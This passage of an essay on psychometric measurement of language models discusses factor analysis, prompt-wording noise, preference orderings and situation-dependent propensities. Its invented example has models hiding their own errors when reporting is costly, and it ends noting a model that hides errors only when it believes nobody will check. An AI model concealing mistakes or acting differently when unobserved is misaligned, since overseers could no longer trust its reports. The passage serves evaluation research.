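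Another study they describe gave a more favourable result. Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) found that a personality test was reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models, but they created their respondents by adding descriptions of different people to the prompt. If a prompt describes a shy librarian, a good model will give shy answers throughout the test. The resulting factors may reflect what the model has learned about how traits go together in people, rather than traits of its own.

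Jung and colleagues didn't run a factor analysis because they saw no justified way to assemble a sample of language models. Each respondent could be a different model, or the same model playing a different character, and the choice matters because a factor describes whatever varies in the sample.

Borsboom, whose standard for measurement Truong and Koyejo adopt, has made a related argument about people. A latent trait that separates respondents from one another need not describe a process inside any of them. The correlations between individuals can even have the opposite sign from those within each individual. Take two invented models that answer the same questions in several runs:

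| Model | Shorter answers | Accuracy | Longer answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 words | 60% | 200 words | 50% |
| Y | 300 words | 90% | 400 words | 80% |

Model Y writes longer answers than model X and is more accurate, so length and accuracy correlate positively between models. Within each model, longer answers are less accurate, perhaps because the model writes more when it has difficulty with a question. Someone who saw only the averages might make X less accurate by telling it to write longer answers.

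In Ali's experiments, overall skill was the largest factor across 24 models, but no factor appeared across separately seeded runs of one model. We can infer from the skill factor that some models know more than others, but not that a single component called "skill" operates inside each of them.

To support a claim about the inside of a model, researchers can change the model and measure the effect. For example, they could train it on chemistry alone and then test it on other subjects. This would show whether scores on the items change together in a single model, but it wouldn't locate the trait in the network.

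### Treating instability as noise or as context

Defenders of latent positions can accept much of this evidence and still keep the method. People also answer differently when a survey's wording changes. Survey researchers respond by using many items and estimating how much the wording affects the answers, rather than concluding that people have no opinions.

We can do the same for a language model. If different wordings move its position with a standard deviation of w, and repeated runs add noise with a standard deviation of r, the standard error is

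√(w²/K + r²/(KR))

for K wordings with R runs of each. If w and r are both 0.5, then one wording run 100 times gives a standard error of 0.50. Using 25 wordings four times each takes the same number of runs and gives 0.11. Repeating a single prompt can therefore create false confidence. The many identical answers in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* show how stable a model can look when its wording hardly changes.

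Averaging makes sense only for differences that we want to ignore. An evaluator may want to average over the order of options, because the order has no bearing on which policy a model supports. But a French user gets only the French answers, which an average over French and English could misrepresent. It is more useful to report a position for each language, with enough stable anchor items to put the positions on the same scale. This gives up the claim that the model has a single political position, but still provides a description that users can check.

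Preferences may also be too complicated for any single scale. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can represent all three choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings predict models' choices better than one. The researchers varied order, wording and labels when collecting the choices, so those features are less likely to explain the result. The data included jokes, moral dilemmas and factual comparisons, such as which of two cities has more people.

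Better questions can prevent some of this instability. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "equal" or "depends" when they face a moral dilemma, so that an arbitrary choice doesn't count as a preference. The researchers report the share of these answers separately and exclude them when ranking the model's values.

Another approach, used in *AI Revealed Preferences*, is to have a model pick one of two tasks and then do the one it picked. Economists use this design with people because someone who must live with a choice has a reason to answer honestly. It is less clear that a language model has such a reason, but the design at least records the choice in the same setting as the work.

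### Propensities as functions of the situation

A *propensity* is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as admitting mistakes, rather than an ability. A single number may describe it badly because it depends on the circumstances. We can instead estimate the chance of the behaviour as a function of some feature of the situation.

In the invented example below, two models each make an error and can report or hide it. The evaluator varies how serious the consequences of reporting are, from none (0) to failure of the whole task (4).

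| Model | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Cost 3 | Cost 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| B | 98% | 92% | 73% | 38% | 12% | 63% |

Both models have the same average, but B is much more honest than A when honesty has little downside and much less honest when the downside is large. A company might prefer B for routine summaries but should not prefer it for checking safety-critical work.

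An ordinary 2PL with positive discriminations can't represent this difference well, because it would predict that one model is more likely than the other to report at every cost, and here the curves cross. B follows σ(4 − 1.5c), where c is the cost, and A doesn't respond to cost. We therefore need a slope for each model as well as a position. Huang's curve similarly gives each configuration its own s, so that some change their verdict abruptly and others gradually.

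On this approach, a changed answer no longer counts as a measurement failure if the change depends on a known feature of the situation. The function can also include order effects, just as a model of choices includes the pull α. But a function with enough features can fit almost any set of answers, so a good fit to the original data is weak evidence.

The evaluator therefore has to predict behaviour in situations not used in the fit. A curve fitted to model B's behaviour at costs from 0 to 3 predicts that B will report its error 12% of the time at cost 4. If B actually reports it 60% of the time, the curve is wrong, or "cost" as the evaluator defined it isn't the feature that B responds to. Choosing the features is the hard part, because someone has to decide in advance which differences between situations matter and how to score them. An evaluator who uses a curve based on cost will also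 miss a model that hides errors only when it believes nobody will check.
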